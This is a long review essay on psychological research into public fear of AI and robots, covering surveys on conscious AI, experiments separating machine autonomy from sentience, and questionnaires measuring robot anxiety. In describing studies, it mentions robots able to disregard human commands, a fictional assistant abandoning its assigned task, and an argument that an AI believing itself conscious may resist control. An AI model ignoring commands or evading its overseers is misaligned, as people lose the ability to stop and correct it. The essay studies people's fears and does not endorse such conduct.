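Feeling threatened by machines may also change how people treat each other. According to PsyPost, Feng Yu's team at Wuhan University ran three experiments in China on robots and people's preference for hierarchy. In the first, 270 people read either that robots might take over human jobs or that robots were just a fad. Those who read about robots taking jobs felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control more strongly preferred strict social rankings.

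The second experiment, with 400 people, tested whether the loss of control was the cause. Half the participants wrote about a time when they had felt firmly in control, and the threatening article did not make hierarchy more attractive to them. In the third, 458 people watched robots either perform tasks well or struggle, and read an essay that described society as either well prepared for AI or lacking the necessary laws. Competent robots increased the preference for workplace hierarchy only among people who had read that society wasn't ready.

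These results suggest that people wanted order more than they wanted their rank back. Neither a memory of being in control nor good laws would make humans any better than robots. The memory might also have soothed wounded pride, but the effect of the laws is hard to explain that way. Yu points out that the participants all came from a country with a relatively high acceptance of hierarchy, so people elsewhere might respond differently.

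*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025), which two members of the same team also worked on, links robots to a decline in kindness. Its first evidence is a 2017 survey of 27,901 people in 28 European countries. People who felt more threatened by robots tended to live in countries that scored lower on an index of helping and giving. The correlation was weak, at −0.13 or −0.06 depending on how the team calculated the threat. The index gives one number per country and follows national wealth very closely (a correlation of 0.81), so it provides little information about individuals. The team's control variables did include wealth and inequality.

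The experiments are better evidence. In several of them, making robots seem more threatening reduced people's willingness to help others, apparently by making them anxious about everyone's future, which Xu and colleagues call collective anxiety. In the last one, 161 people could write letters of encouragement to people who needed help, and those who felt more threatened helped less. But in an experiment with 400 people, the threat reduced willingness to help outsiders but not members of their own group.

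This is hard to reconcile with Jackson, Castelo and Gray's finding that robot workers make people's shared human identity seem more important. Their participants became more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives, and divided pay more equally between groups in an economic simulation.

One possible explanation is that people unite when they merely notice a common rival but look after their own when they feel threatened by it. That can't be the whole answer, because in one of Jackson's studies the people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about other human groups. The results may also depend on the kind of behaviour measured, since telling a researcher that you'd accept a foreigner as a boss takes little effort and writing a letter takes more. Until someone runs both kinds of test on the same people, it seems best to say that robots can change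 who counts as "us", but that nobody knows which way the change usually goes.

### Whose status?

"Status" has meant at least three things in this research. Personal status is someone's standing compared with the people, and now machines, around them. Group identity is what makes humans distinct and valued as a group. Species rank is humanity's place as the most capable species, and evolutionary-status anxiety is anxiety about losing that place.

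Machines can threaten a person's own standing, humanity's standing, or human identity, and one of these threats can occur without the others. AlphaGo didn't lower the standing of an amateur Go player who was never going to be world champion, but she might still mind that a machine had surpassed humans. An android that passes for a person but isn't very intelligent blurs human identity without surpassing anyone.

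| Research | What people rated | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yogeeswaran and colleagues | Danger to jobs and safety; danger to human uniqueness | Realistic threat and group identity |
| Grundke | Their own standing beside a better partner | Personal status |
| OwnYourAI | Their own control and competence | Self-confidence, which is close to personal status |
| American Marketing Association | AI as a threat to humanity | Group identity, probably mixed with physical danger |
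| Santoro and Monin; *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* | Which traits are essential to humans | Group identity |
| PsyPost; Xu and colleagues | Preference for hierarchy; willingness to help | Side effects on relations between people |

None of these measures covers how people feel about their species' rank. Yogeeswaran and colleagues came closest by telling people that robots in general could outperform humans in general. But their identity questionnaire was about human uniqueness. Someone could believe that humans are unique but second best, and the questionnaire would miss how they felt about being second.

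People in these experiments may not have believed that AI had overtaken humans. Before their main study, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each of the 20 attributes. Simmons reports that they rated humans higher on every one, including doing computations and remembering things.

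## Does a conscious machine frighten people more than an unconscious one?

Marketing researchers found that they could calm people about a superior AI by telling them that it wasn't conscious and was better only at particular tasks. If being told that it wasn't conscious helped, people should fear a machine more when they believe it is conscious. Most Americans do say that a conscious AI would be more dangerous. But many people also assume that a conscious machine has a will of its own, and when experimenters separate consciousness from will, will seems to worry people more.

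### What people tell pollsters

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. The survey used "subjective experience" to cover both perceiving things and having feelings such as pleasure and pain. It asked when AI systems with subjective experience might exist, and whether they would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it.

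| | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI with subjective experience is more dangerous | 59% | 46% |
| Disagree | 14% | 25% |
| Median chance that such AI already existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Median chance that it will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Median chance that it will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Median chance that it will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The forecasts depend a lot on how the question was asked. The figures for 2024, 2034 and 2100 come from people who gave a probability for each date. Others gave a year for each probability, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both surveyed groups. Members of the public who gave years put a 90% chance at 2075 (median), which is hard to reconcile with the 60% chance by 2100 from those who gave probabilities. People who gave years couldn't answer "never", which probably made their dates earlier.

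For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. The experts thought it highly probable that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle.

Dreksler's team didn't ask people why they thought conscious AI would be more dangerous. Some may have assumed it would be more capable, since most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most AI researchers didn't think any of the listed abilities required it, and they were also less likely to see conscious AI as more dangerous. This is consistent with that explanation, although researchers differ from the public in many other ways.

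The longest series of polls on the subject is the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS). It is run by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to all sentient beings. The institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports the newest wave, a survey of 1,344 US adults in November 2026. Support for a ban on creating sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in the newest wave, in which 85% also wanted AI to be subservient to humans.

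Support for a ban was much lower in Dreksler's survey, where 31% of the public wanted governments to ban AI with subjective experience and 41% opposed it. Part of the gap arises because AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion. Among those who took a side in Dreksler's survey, 43% supported a ban.

Recruitment also matters, because Dreksler's team found its public sample through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the AIMS questions to Prolific users and to a more representative sample. Support for the ban was 57% on Prolific and 66% in the other sample. The Prolific users also felt less threatened by AI and had more experience of it, but their experience and other measured differences didn't explain most of the gap. Differences in wording may explain the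 rest of the difference between Dreksler's survey and AIMS.

One survey figure reported as fear of sentient machines probably measures fear of AI, conscious or not. In *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, Gault (2026) reports that more than 82% of respondents in the latest AIMS wave believed sentient machines would harm humans, up from 69% in 2021. But the AIMS questions on this are about whether "robots/AIs" may be harmful and don't mention sentience. The 69% also matches a 2021 result about AI in general.

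The AIMS results give a reason to doubt that belief in conscious machines is behind the recent rise in fear. Fear of AI rose a good deal between 2021 and 2026, but the share of Americans who thought some current AIs were sentient went from 18% to about 17%. The share who saw feelings and emotions in AI rose after ChatGPT came out, then fell back to its 2021 level. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, told Gault that people's reactions had more to do with job losses, data centres and low-quality AI content. Expecting conscious AI soon might still have made people more afraid.

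### The same assistant, with and without a mind

An opinion poll can't separate consciousness from everything people associate with it. Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate them in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Everyone read about Corion, a fictional assistant that calculated, solved problems and looked up information, but the experimenters varied the description of its mind.

In the autonomy experiment, half the participants read that Corion could turn itself on whenever it liked and acted independently of others. In their version, when a breeze cooled the room, Corion switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation.

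In the sentience experiment, some participants read that the same breeze gave Corion intense pleasure and left it contented for a long time, while others read that Corion felt nothing.

Everyone then read about a bad day at work, when the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants then rated three statements about harm on a scale from 1 to 7, such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations. Because these statements were about AI in general, not Corion, the experiments tested whether reading about one imaginary assistant changes how people feel about the whole technology, and a page of text may be too short to do that.

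Both descriptions did raise the ratings of harm, by about half a point each. Pauketat's team reported the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other group) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size was 0.28 for autonomy and 0.32 for sentience. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read about the sentient Corion would be more worried than one who had read about the unfeeling Corion about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if sentience had no effect.

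Judging by these figures, sentience seems at least as frightening as autonomy. But describing Corion as having feelings also made it seem more autonomous, by 37 points out of 100, compared with 63 points when it was described as autonomous. Readers' worry may have come from this perceived autonomy.

The autonomy experiment has the same problem in reverse, since readers of that text also thought Corion was more sentient. Neither experiment can show which belief raised the fear.

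### Separating feeling from will

To get around this, the team told every participant whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, so no one had to guess whether a machine with feelings also made its own decisions. One group read that Corion was both, another that it was neither, a third that it was only autonomous, and a fourth that it was only sentient. The researchers could then compare everyone who read about a sentient Corion with everyone who read about an unfeeling one, with autonomy roughly balanced between them.

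People who had just read whether Corion was autonomous still saw it as more autonomous when it was sentient, but this effect shrank from a d of 1.64 to a bit over 0.4. The effect of sentience on fear disappeared.

| Description of Corion | Harm from AI | Support for bans on advanced AI | Moral treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous or not (254 people) | 0.28 | No clear effect | 0.44 |
| Sentient or not (256 people) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 (borderline) |
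| Both varied (741 people): effect of autonomy | 0.24 | No clear effect | 0.22 |
| Both varied (741 people): effect of sentience | No clear effect | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Both varied again (1,451 people): effect of autonomy | 0.11 | No clear effect | 0.24 |
| Both varied again (1,451 people): effect of sentience | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.28 |

All effects are reported as d. Those for the last two experiments were converted from the test statistics that Pauketat and colleagues published.

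Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment that varied it, but sentience did so only when readers had to infer how autonomous Corion was. In the largest experiment, an exploratory analysis suggested that describing Corion as sentient raised fear by making it seem more autonomous. This is decent evidence that people who say they fear conscious machines are at least partly afraid of the machines' autonomy.

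This evidence is limited, though. In the largest experiment, autonomy explained only about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm, and the result was barely statistically significant. A significant effect can also be nearly the same size as a nonsignificant one. Pauketat's team directly compared the effects of autonomy and sentience only for all the reactions combined, not for fear alone.

That combined analysis pooled 42 effects from the four experiments and found that sentience mattered more than autonomy, with an average d of 0.90 against 0.70. But most of the reactions it covered were something other than fear, such as how much of a mind people saw in Corion, where the effect of sentience was very large (2.14 in the sentience experiment), and how well people thought AI should be treated. The pooled figures therefore don't show that sentience frightens people more than autonomy does,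 and the crossed experiments suggest that autonomy frightens them more.

The change between experiments may have other causes. The first crossed experiment took place after ChatGPT came out, and the team suggests that news about AI may have changed how people reacted. The labels "autonomy" and "sentience" might also have confused people whose own idea of sentience includes free will. The team removed the labels for the last experiment, and sentience still had no clear effect on fear.

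The conscious rebel of fiction has both feelings and a will. In the first crossed experiment, a Corion with both was only just more frightening than one with neither or one with feelings alone. In the larger experiment, no combination was reliably more frightening than any other. Perhaps that's because Corion did nothing more threatening with its freedom than read about the wind instead of doing its sums.

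### Robots that can say no

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested a more worrying kind of autonomy, in which robots can disregard human commands. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks and told some viewers that the robots had this ability, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

People who watched the disobedient robots saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and also to human identity and distinctiveness. They viewed robots more negatively and opposed robotics research more. Both kinds of perceived threat helped to explain these reactions statistically, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety often explained more.

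Domin in *R.U.R.* would have predicted this, since he doesn't mind superior robots as long as they take orders. But the two kinds of robot weren't equally safe, because a robot that can ignore the word "stop" is more dangerous than one that can't, regardless of how people feel about human rank.

The experiment also shows that a robot doesn't need to be conscious to frighten people. A machine can ignore a command without having feelings, as a badly programmed lift might.

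Viewers in Złotowski's study became more opposed to research, while readers in Pauketat's didn't become more supportive of bans when Corion was autonomous. Much of this difference is probably due to the questions asked. Pauketat and colleagues asked about bans on things such as sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans, and someone alarmed by an assistant that sets its own goals has no obvious reason to want either banned.

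### Machines that seem to feel

A sentient machine may disturb people even if they don't expect it to harm them. Psychologists call the judgement that something can think, plan or feel *mind perception*. A common theory divides the perceived mind into agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain, hunger and fear. People can mistakenly see experience in a machine that has none, or miss it in one that has it.

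In "Feeling Robots and Human Zombies" (2012), the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued that machines become unnerving when people see them as capable of experience. In one experiment, people read about a computer that could feel, a computer that could plan and act by itself, or an ordinary computer. People were most unnerved by the computer that could feel.

This result is harder to explain away than that of the sentience experiment with Corion. People found the computer with a will less unnerving than the feeling computer, so the feeling computer's apparent will can't be the only reason it unnerved them.

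But "unnerving" and "harmful to future generations" are different reactions. Gray and Wegner also found that people were unnerved by a man who couldn't feel anything, though they presumably didn't see him as a threat to humanity. It seems more likely that people expect humans to have feelings and machines not to, and are unnerved when either violates that expectation. That would make this reaction closer to the uncanny valley than to the fear of revolt, even though it can arise without a human face.

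Pauketat and colleagues cite findings that complicate the idea that a machine's feelings make it creepy while its will makes it dangerous. In one, people found an AI with both thought and emotion scarier than an AI with only one of them. In another, people felt uneasy about a complex AI whether or not it had a human-like body, but found a simple algorithm uncanny only when it had one. Feelings may add to the fear of a machine that is already capable, even if they don't make a simple machine frightening.

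Researchers also disagree about which capacities people want to keep for themselves. In their explanation, Gray and Wegner treat feeling as belonging to humans and not machines. Pauketat's team cites earlier research in which people felt more threatened by nonhumans with capacities that seem uniquely human, such as wisdom or autonomy. The capacity to feel pain threatened them less, since chickens and chimpanzees have it too.

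The two views could both be right, because people compare machines with other machines and humans with other animals. Evolutionary-status anxiety depends on the comparison with animals. A machine that can suffer has only matched animals such as chickens, so it doesn't threaten humanity's rank. If the status hypothesis is right, sentience alone shouldn't be very threatening, but intelligence and independence should be. The experiments with Corion fit that prediction, but they fit a simple fear of harm just as well, since feelings don't make a machine better at hurting people.

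### Sympathy and fear together

Describing Corion as sentient affected sympathy much more consistently than fear. In both crossed experiments, it made people more likely to agree that AIs deserve respect and that damaging them without their consent is wrong. It also made people more willing to take fairness to AIs into account. Describing Corion as autonomous also increased moral concern, though less consistently. People had the least concern for AIs when Corion was described as having neither capacity.

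This makes support for banning sentient AI hard to interpret. Someone might want a ban because a sentient machine could turn on us, or because we could make it suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued, for the machines' sake, for a moratorium on research that might create artificial suffering. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, their report on an earlier wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) classify support for such bans as moral consideration for AI. The 69% who supported a ban in the latest wave therefore include an unknown number of people who are concerned for the machines. Dreksler and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their results can't show whether people want safeguards to protect humans, AI systems or both.

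People seem fairly comfortable with the idea of a sentient AI that they protect and control. Dreksler's participants tended to agree that an AI with subjective experience should have legal protection and be cared for like a pet. They also thought it should behave honestly and answer for its actions. They were least willing to give it autonomy, civil and political rights, or rights to things like energy and self-development. In the latest AIMS wave, 64% said that sentient AIs deserve respect, and many of them must also be among the 85% who want AI to be subservient.

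That 85% could support the status hypothesis, since subservience is a matter of rank, but people also have a practical reason to want obedient machines, because they don't revolt. Anthis makes the connection to status in the Sentience Institute's announcement, where he says that humanity is starting to live alongside "another apex species" and calls this deeply threatening. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to ask whether people would still want subservience from an AI that was certain to be harmless.

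Between 2021 and 2026, fear grew and sympathy fell. The share of Americans who think sentient AIs deserve respect dropped from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards dropped from 59% to 51%. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis suggested in 2023 that paying more attention to the risks of AI might reduce concern for AI's interests.

The experiments don't contradict this. Believing that a machine can feel may make a person more sympathetic, while news about jobs or extinction makes the same person less inclined to act on that sympathy. But a trend in five polls can't show that fear caused the decline. People may have become less sympathetic because they now use chatbots every day and think of them as tools.

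Some people see sympathy for AIs as the danger. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) insists that AIs aren't conscious but argues that it may be impossible to control one that believes it might be. His fear is about what the AI believes and how people respond, so it doesn't depend on the AI having feelings.

In the robot stories, a machine's capacity to suffer often makes it both sympathetic and frightening, because mistreatment gives it a motive for revenge. All participants in the Corion experiments read that the boss had treated Corion unfairly, but Pauketat and colleagues didn't ask them whether it might retaliate. A direct test would vary both whether Corion has feelings and how the boss treats it, then ask people what they expect Corion to do next. If they expected trouble mainly when Corion was both sentient and mistreated, consciousness would matter to the fear of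 revolt in a way that general questions about harm can miss.

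## How do researchers measure fear of artificial beings?

The three statements about harm that people rated after reading about Corion form a small attitude scale. Psychologists prefer several statements to one because people can misread any single statement, and averaging the ratings reduces the effect of a misreading. Much of what we know about fear of machines comes from questionnaires. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys.

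### Building a scale

Researchers start by defining what they want to measure and writing statements about it, called items. Some derive the items from theory. According to Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, the Japanese team that developed the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) instead began with people's free-form answers about their anxieties. Participants then rate how far they agree with each item, often from 1 to 7. Researchers reverse the scores for items that express a liking for robots, such as "I would feel relaxed talking with robots".

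Researchers then usually use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items people tend to answer alike. Each group is a factor, and an item's "loading" shows how closely it follows that factor. Researchers name each factor using their own judgment of what its items have in common, and the name may suit some items much better than others.

A scale is reliable if its items give consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is

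α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Researchers generally want at least 0.7. Adding items raises alpha, so ten items that correlate at only 0.34 on average still reach about 0.84. A very high alpha isn't always good news either, because it may mean that people answered the same question several times.

Validity is harder to establish. A scale is valid if it measures what its name suggests. Ten questions about spiders could be reliable, but they wouldn't measure fear of robots. Researchers can check whether scores agree with those from a similar scale, or whether they change when they should. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*. They tested their 12 items on people in the same room as a robot, and scores changed with the robot's speed. One part of the scale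 measures "ominousness", but the scale as a whole is about danger from a particular robot, which is closer to fear of physical harm than to fear of an uprising.

### Emotions and living beings

The NARS dates from 2006 and has 14 items, which HRI Scale Database's *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale* (2024) lists in English. Two come close to the fear of conscious machines: "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions" and "Something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings". The original scale groups both with items about depending on robots and about robots' influence on children, so researchers can't tell from the group's average alone which worry produced it.

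The group also includes the item "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots". "Dominated" could mean a revolt, or only that robots will be as widespread as cars are in many cities. No item in the scale covers a robot's looks, its abilities compared with ours, or robots acting together.

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found that the NARS met nine of 13 standards for developing a scale. The scale's makers reported its reliability and tested its validity, but didn't publish all the items they started with or explain how they dropped some. The database also misprints the item about robots making judgements, changing "I would hate the idea" to "I would have the idea", so anyone who copied that item wouldn't be measuring a negative attitude.

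Versions of the NARS group their items differently. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) describes a version with two parts, one on interacting with robots and one on robots with human characteristics. Researchers have also adapted the NARS for avatars, chatbots and AI. Replacing "robot" with "AI" in a question is convenient, but it can change what people imagine when they answer.

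### The Frankenstein questionnaire

The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire has 30 items, nearly all about humanoid robots or the people who make them. Its name comes from Kaplan's idea that Western cultures treat the act of creation itself as taboo. In *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire*, Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn gave the questionnaire to 1,000 people in Japan and 146 in a Western sample, then analysed the Western answers together with a subsample of the Japanese ones. The five factors they found were general negative attitudes, general positive attitudes, objections of principle, trust in the robots' creators, and fears about human relationships.

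The item closest to the fear of a conscious, rebellious android is "I would feel uneasy if humanoid robots really had emotions or independent thoughts". It combines feeling and will, which the Corion experiments separated. The item about robots dominating society grouped with two that call humanoid robots blasphemous, not with the one about emotions. People mostly disagreed with that group of items, which averaged 2.55 out of 7 in the Western sample and 3.06 in the Japanese one.

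The factor for general negative attitudes has an alpha of 0.84, but its items are a strange mix. They include fear of robots becoming human, high maintenance costs, and the belief that robot makers would pay accident victims enough compensation. A person could get a fairly high score by agreeing with the items about costs and compensation.

The questionnaire provides some evidence on whether people fear robots because they distrust the owners. In the Western sample, people who trusted the creators less were only slightly more negative about the robots (a correlation of −0.20), and in Japan there was no link (0.01). The compensation item makes this result less clear because it expresses trust in the creators but adds to the negative score. In the Western sample, trust correlated more strongly with objections of principle (−0.34).

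Syrdal and colleagues also found that the five factors were more closely linked in the West, and took this as support for the taboo Kaplan describes. But the factors would also be closely linked if people were simply for or against robots, even without a taboo.

The Japanese subsample scored slightly higher on negative attitudes than the Western one, at 4.31 against 4.23. But in a later survey with stricter sampling, *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn found that British people were more negative than Japanese people. The first survey recruited its Western sample through social media adverts and a university intranet, and perhaps people who answer an advert for a robot survey tend to like robots. The sample's average age was 28, but its youth can't explain why it seemed less negative, because Westerners in their twenties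 were more negative than older ones.

### From robots to AI

The AI Anxiety Scale, by Wang and Wang, has 21 items. Fourteen are about learning to use AI or losing work to it, so the total score is a poor measure of fear of an uprising. For the "AI configuration" factor, people rate how much humanoid AI, such as a humanoid robot, scares or intimidates them. Another factor, "sociotechnical blindness", includes worries that AI will be misused, become autonomous or get out of control.

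Later researchers don't always describe these factors in the same way. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, which used the scale with nursing students, defines AI configuration anxiety as concern about systems failing or malfunctioning. Anyone who compares studies by factor name could therefore confuse fear of a faulty hospital monitor with fear of an android. The alpha reported for this factor is 0.961. With so few items, that implies an average correlation between items of almost 0.9, so people are giving nearly the same answer to each one.

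A German scale measures how threatening people find particular uses of AI. The 891 people who took it in 2019 rated AI that recognizes something, predicts it, recommends an action or decides by itself. Each group rated AI in one area, either loans, job applicants or medical treatment. In all three areas, people found AI that decides by itself the most threatening. This fits the evidence that people worry about machines with a will of their own, although a program that rejects a loan applicant isn't choosing its own goals.

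Here is how the four scales cover the five parts of the uprising scenario.

| Scale | Human looks | Consciousness | Acting as a group | Revolt | Surpassing us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARS | No | Emotions and "living beings" | No | Perhaps, in "dominated by robots" | No |
| Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire | Yes, in nearly every item | Yes, mixed with independent thought | No | Perhaps, in the same item | No |
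| AI Anxiety Scale | Yes | No | No | Loss of control, but not rebellion | Only in taking jobs |
| German threat scale | No | No | No | No, only decisions without a human | No |

None of them mentions machines banding together, so someone terrified of a robot army would have no way to report the army.

### Newer scales

In *The Social Anatomy of AI Anxiety* (2025), Uğur and Dursun gave 1,151 adults questions adapted from existing scales. Fear of revolt, which they called "cybernetic-revolt fear," was one of nine separate dimensions they found, alongside others such as fear of losing work and general anxiety about AI. This is some evidence that people who fear a revolt aren't just expressing their other worries about AI. But the questions came from different scales, so some may have grouped together because they were worded similarly.

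*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) presents a 13-item scale with a separate part on concern that AI might become conscious. The scale's developers tested the items on respondents simulated by a language model and planned a traditional validation study for later. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of science fiction, so the fears in the simulated responses may come from stories about robots.

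For *Who Fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), researchers ran three focus groups, wrote 37 items about fears such as job losses and social inequality, and tested them on 303 people. The items formed a single factor, whereas Uğur and Dursun had nine. The two results are compatible because the number of factors depends on which subjects researchers include, and Uğur and Dursun deliberately included nine.

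Several recent studies measure existential fears. One distinguishes anxiety about coming disruption from "annihilation anxiety", which concerns human identity and autonomy. *Suspicious of AI?* has three items about threats to oneself and three about threats to society, such as worrying that "something bad is going to happen to society" because of AI. These items measure dread directly but don't specify what people dread. *The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)* criticizes earlier measures for using narrow samples and confusing anxiety with stress.

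### Surveys before 2023

Researchers asked about machine takeover long before they had scales to measure fear of it. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

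Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, asking what would follow if machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, the experts gave an 18% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. People who had attended conferences on human-level AI gave it 24%, while respondents from the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave it 8%. The response rate was 65% in the first group and 29% in the second, so the overall average gives more weight to the more worried group.

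The European Union interviewed about 27,000 people face to face for each of its Eurobarometer surveys. In 2012, 70% had a positive view of robots, and in 2017, 61% had a positive view of "robots and artificial intelligence". Attitudes may have worsened, but the question had also changed. In 2017, 88% agreed that these technologies need careful management, though people could agree with that without being afraid of them.

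Liang and Lee built a fear scale from four items in a large survey of Americans' fears. One item was "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". About a quarter of the population had heightened fear on this scale, though the other three items covered AI in general, robots replacing workers and people trusting AI to do work.

For "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a representative sample of British adults about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. Cave and Dihal had classified dominance, or using AI to gain power over others, as a hope, but it worried people more than it excited them.

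Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for a 2019 report. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than today's median worker, 34% expected harmful results. That included 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. The question didn't specify how machines would cause the harm, so the answers don't show how many of the 12% were thinking of a revolt. Since 2023, pollsters have asked about extinction more directly, and the results depend heavily on the wording.

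### What is an answer worth?

Many people who answer these surveys have hardly thought about the subject. In "Scary Robots", 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. People will also give opinions about things that don't exist. In the 1970s, researchers in Cincinnati asked residents about an invented "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position on it. People asked about conscious robots may likewise form a view on the spot, perhaps based on a recent film.

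The wording of the items can also influence the answers. It's hard to disagree that "something bad might happen", since that is always possible. The Frankenstein questionnaire includes the claim that humanoid robots may make us "even lazier", which implies that we are already lazy. In Japan, people who agreed with it tended to like robots, while in the West they tended not to, so Syrdal's team left it out of the score. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) reports that using "we" instead of "I" is associated with seeing AI as more of a threat, so a question about what robots will do to "us" might get more worried answers than one about what they'll do to "me".

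Another problem is that people choose to join online samples. In the German study, 82% of participants had the country's highest school certificate. Researchers can still use such a sample to compare how threatening people find different uses of AI, but not to estimate how many Germans feel threatened.

An answer may not reflect fear, because someone can agree that robots may harm future generations and still not feel afraid. The German researchers measured perceived threat and fear separately by asking how threatening people found the AI and then how afraid, frightened or anxious they felt. Those who saw more of a threat tended to feel more fear, but the researchers argue that a threat alone isn't enough to cause it. For example, a zoo visitor may know that a tiger could kill them but not fear it because it is caged.

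The General Attitudes Toward Robots Scale makes a similar distinction. *Born to Fear the Machine?* describes one part as measuring personal unease, with items such as "Robots scare me", and another as measuring reasoned worries about society. A person who expects machines to take over in 2080 might score high only on the second. But even "Robots scare me" relies on people reporting their own feelings, usually with no robot present.

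### The missing question

None of these instruments separately measures anxiety about humans losing their evolutionary status. Some poll may have asked people how they would feel about that loss, but the scales closest to the subject measure something else.

*The Age of Human Comparison With AI* (2026) measures how anxious people become about their personal status when they compare their own competence with AI's. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* defines the threat in similarly personal terms, as harm to someone's opportunities, abilities, career or social standing.

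The Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale measures how far people deny that social robots could have the features they consider essential to being human. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues developed it in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants (*Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, 2024). *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* treats this denial as a feeling of superiority over machines. But people can believe that humans are unique without caring whether humans come first, and the scale, like Yogeeswaran's identity questionnaire, doesn't measure whether they care. In Polish data published in 2026, people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness tended to have only slightly worse attitudes to AI.

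The gap may exist partly because many of these scales are meant to predict whether people will accept a robot or use a program, which has little to do with humanity's rank. Biały and colleagues were also surprised to find almost no studies of attitudes to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Few people may mention rank when researchers ask about their fears. That would count somewhat against the status hypothesis, though people may be embarrassed to admit to this kind of pride.

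A good question would have to exclude danger and lost income, and avoid suggesting that losing a rank is sad. One way is to give two random halves of a sample slightly different versions. The first half would read:

> Imagine that by 2060, AI systems are better than the best humans at science, art and everything else that takes intelligence. They are completely safe, they do only what people ask, and nobody has lost any income because of them. Most diseases can be cured. How would you feel about living in this world?

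The second half would read the same text, except that the AI systems are "almost as good as" the best humans. Both groups would answer on a seven-point scale from "very uneasy" to "very comfortable", with a "don't know" option. The AI systems would outdo nearly everyone in both versions, but the best humans would still rank first in the second. If the first group were clearly more uneasy, humans' loss of first place would be a plausible reason. Detecting a small difference (d = 0.2) would take about 400 people in each group.

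Some people wouldn't believe such clever machines were safe, and might trust the cleverer ones less. Researchers should therefore ask a follow-up question about how safe the machines seemed, to check whether the two groups imagined equally safe worlds. Humans also stay in charge in the draft. If most people are like Domin and don't mind superior machines that obey, the two groups will give much the same answers. If Turing was right that we would feel humbled even with the power to switch the machines off, the first group should be more uneasy.

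## How many people fear that AI will destroy or rule humanity?

Pollsters have asked Americans many times since 2023 whether AI might end humanity. In 2026 the share giving a worried answer ranged from 27% to 73% across polls. None of the questions mentions androids, and most don't specify how AI would end humanity. Someone who imagines a robot army and someone who imagines terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus can therefore give the same answer.

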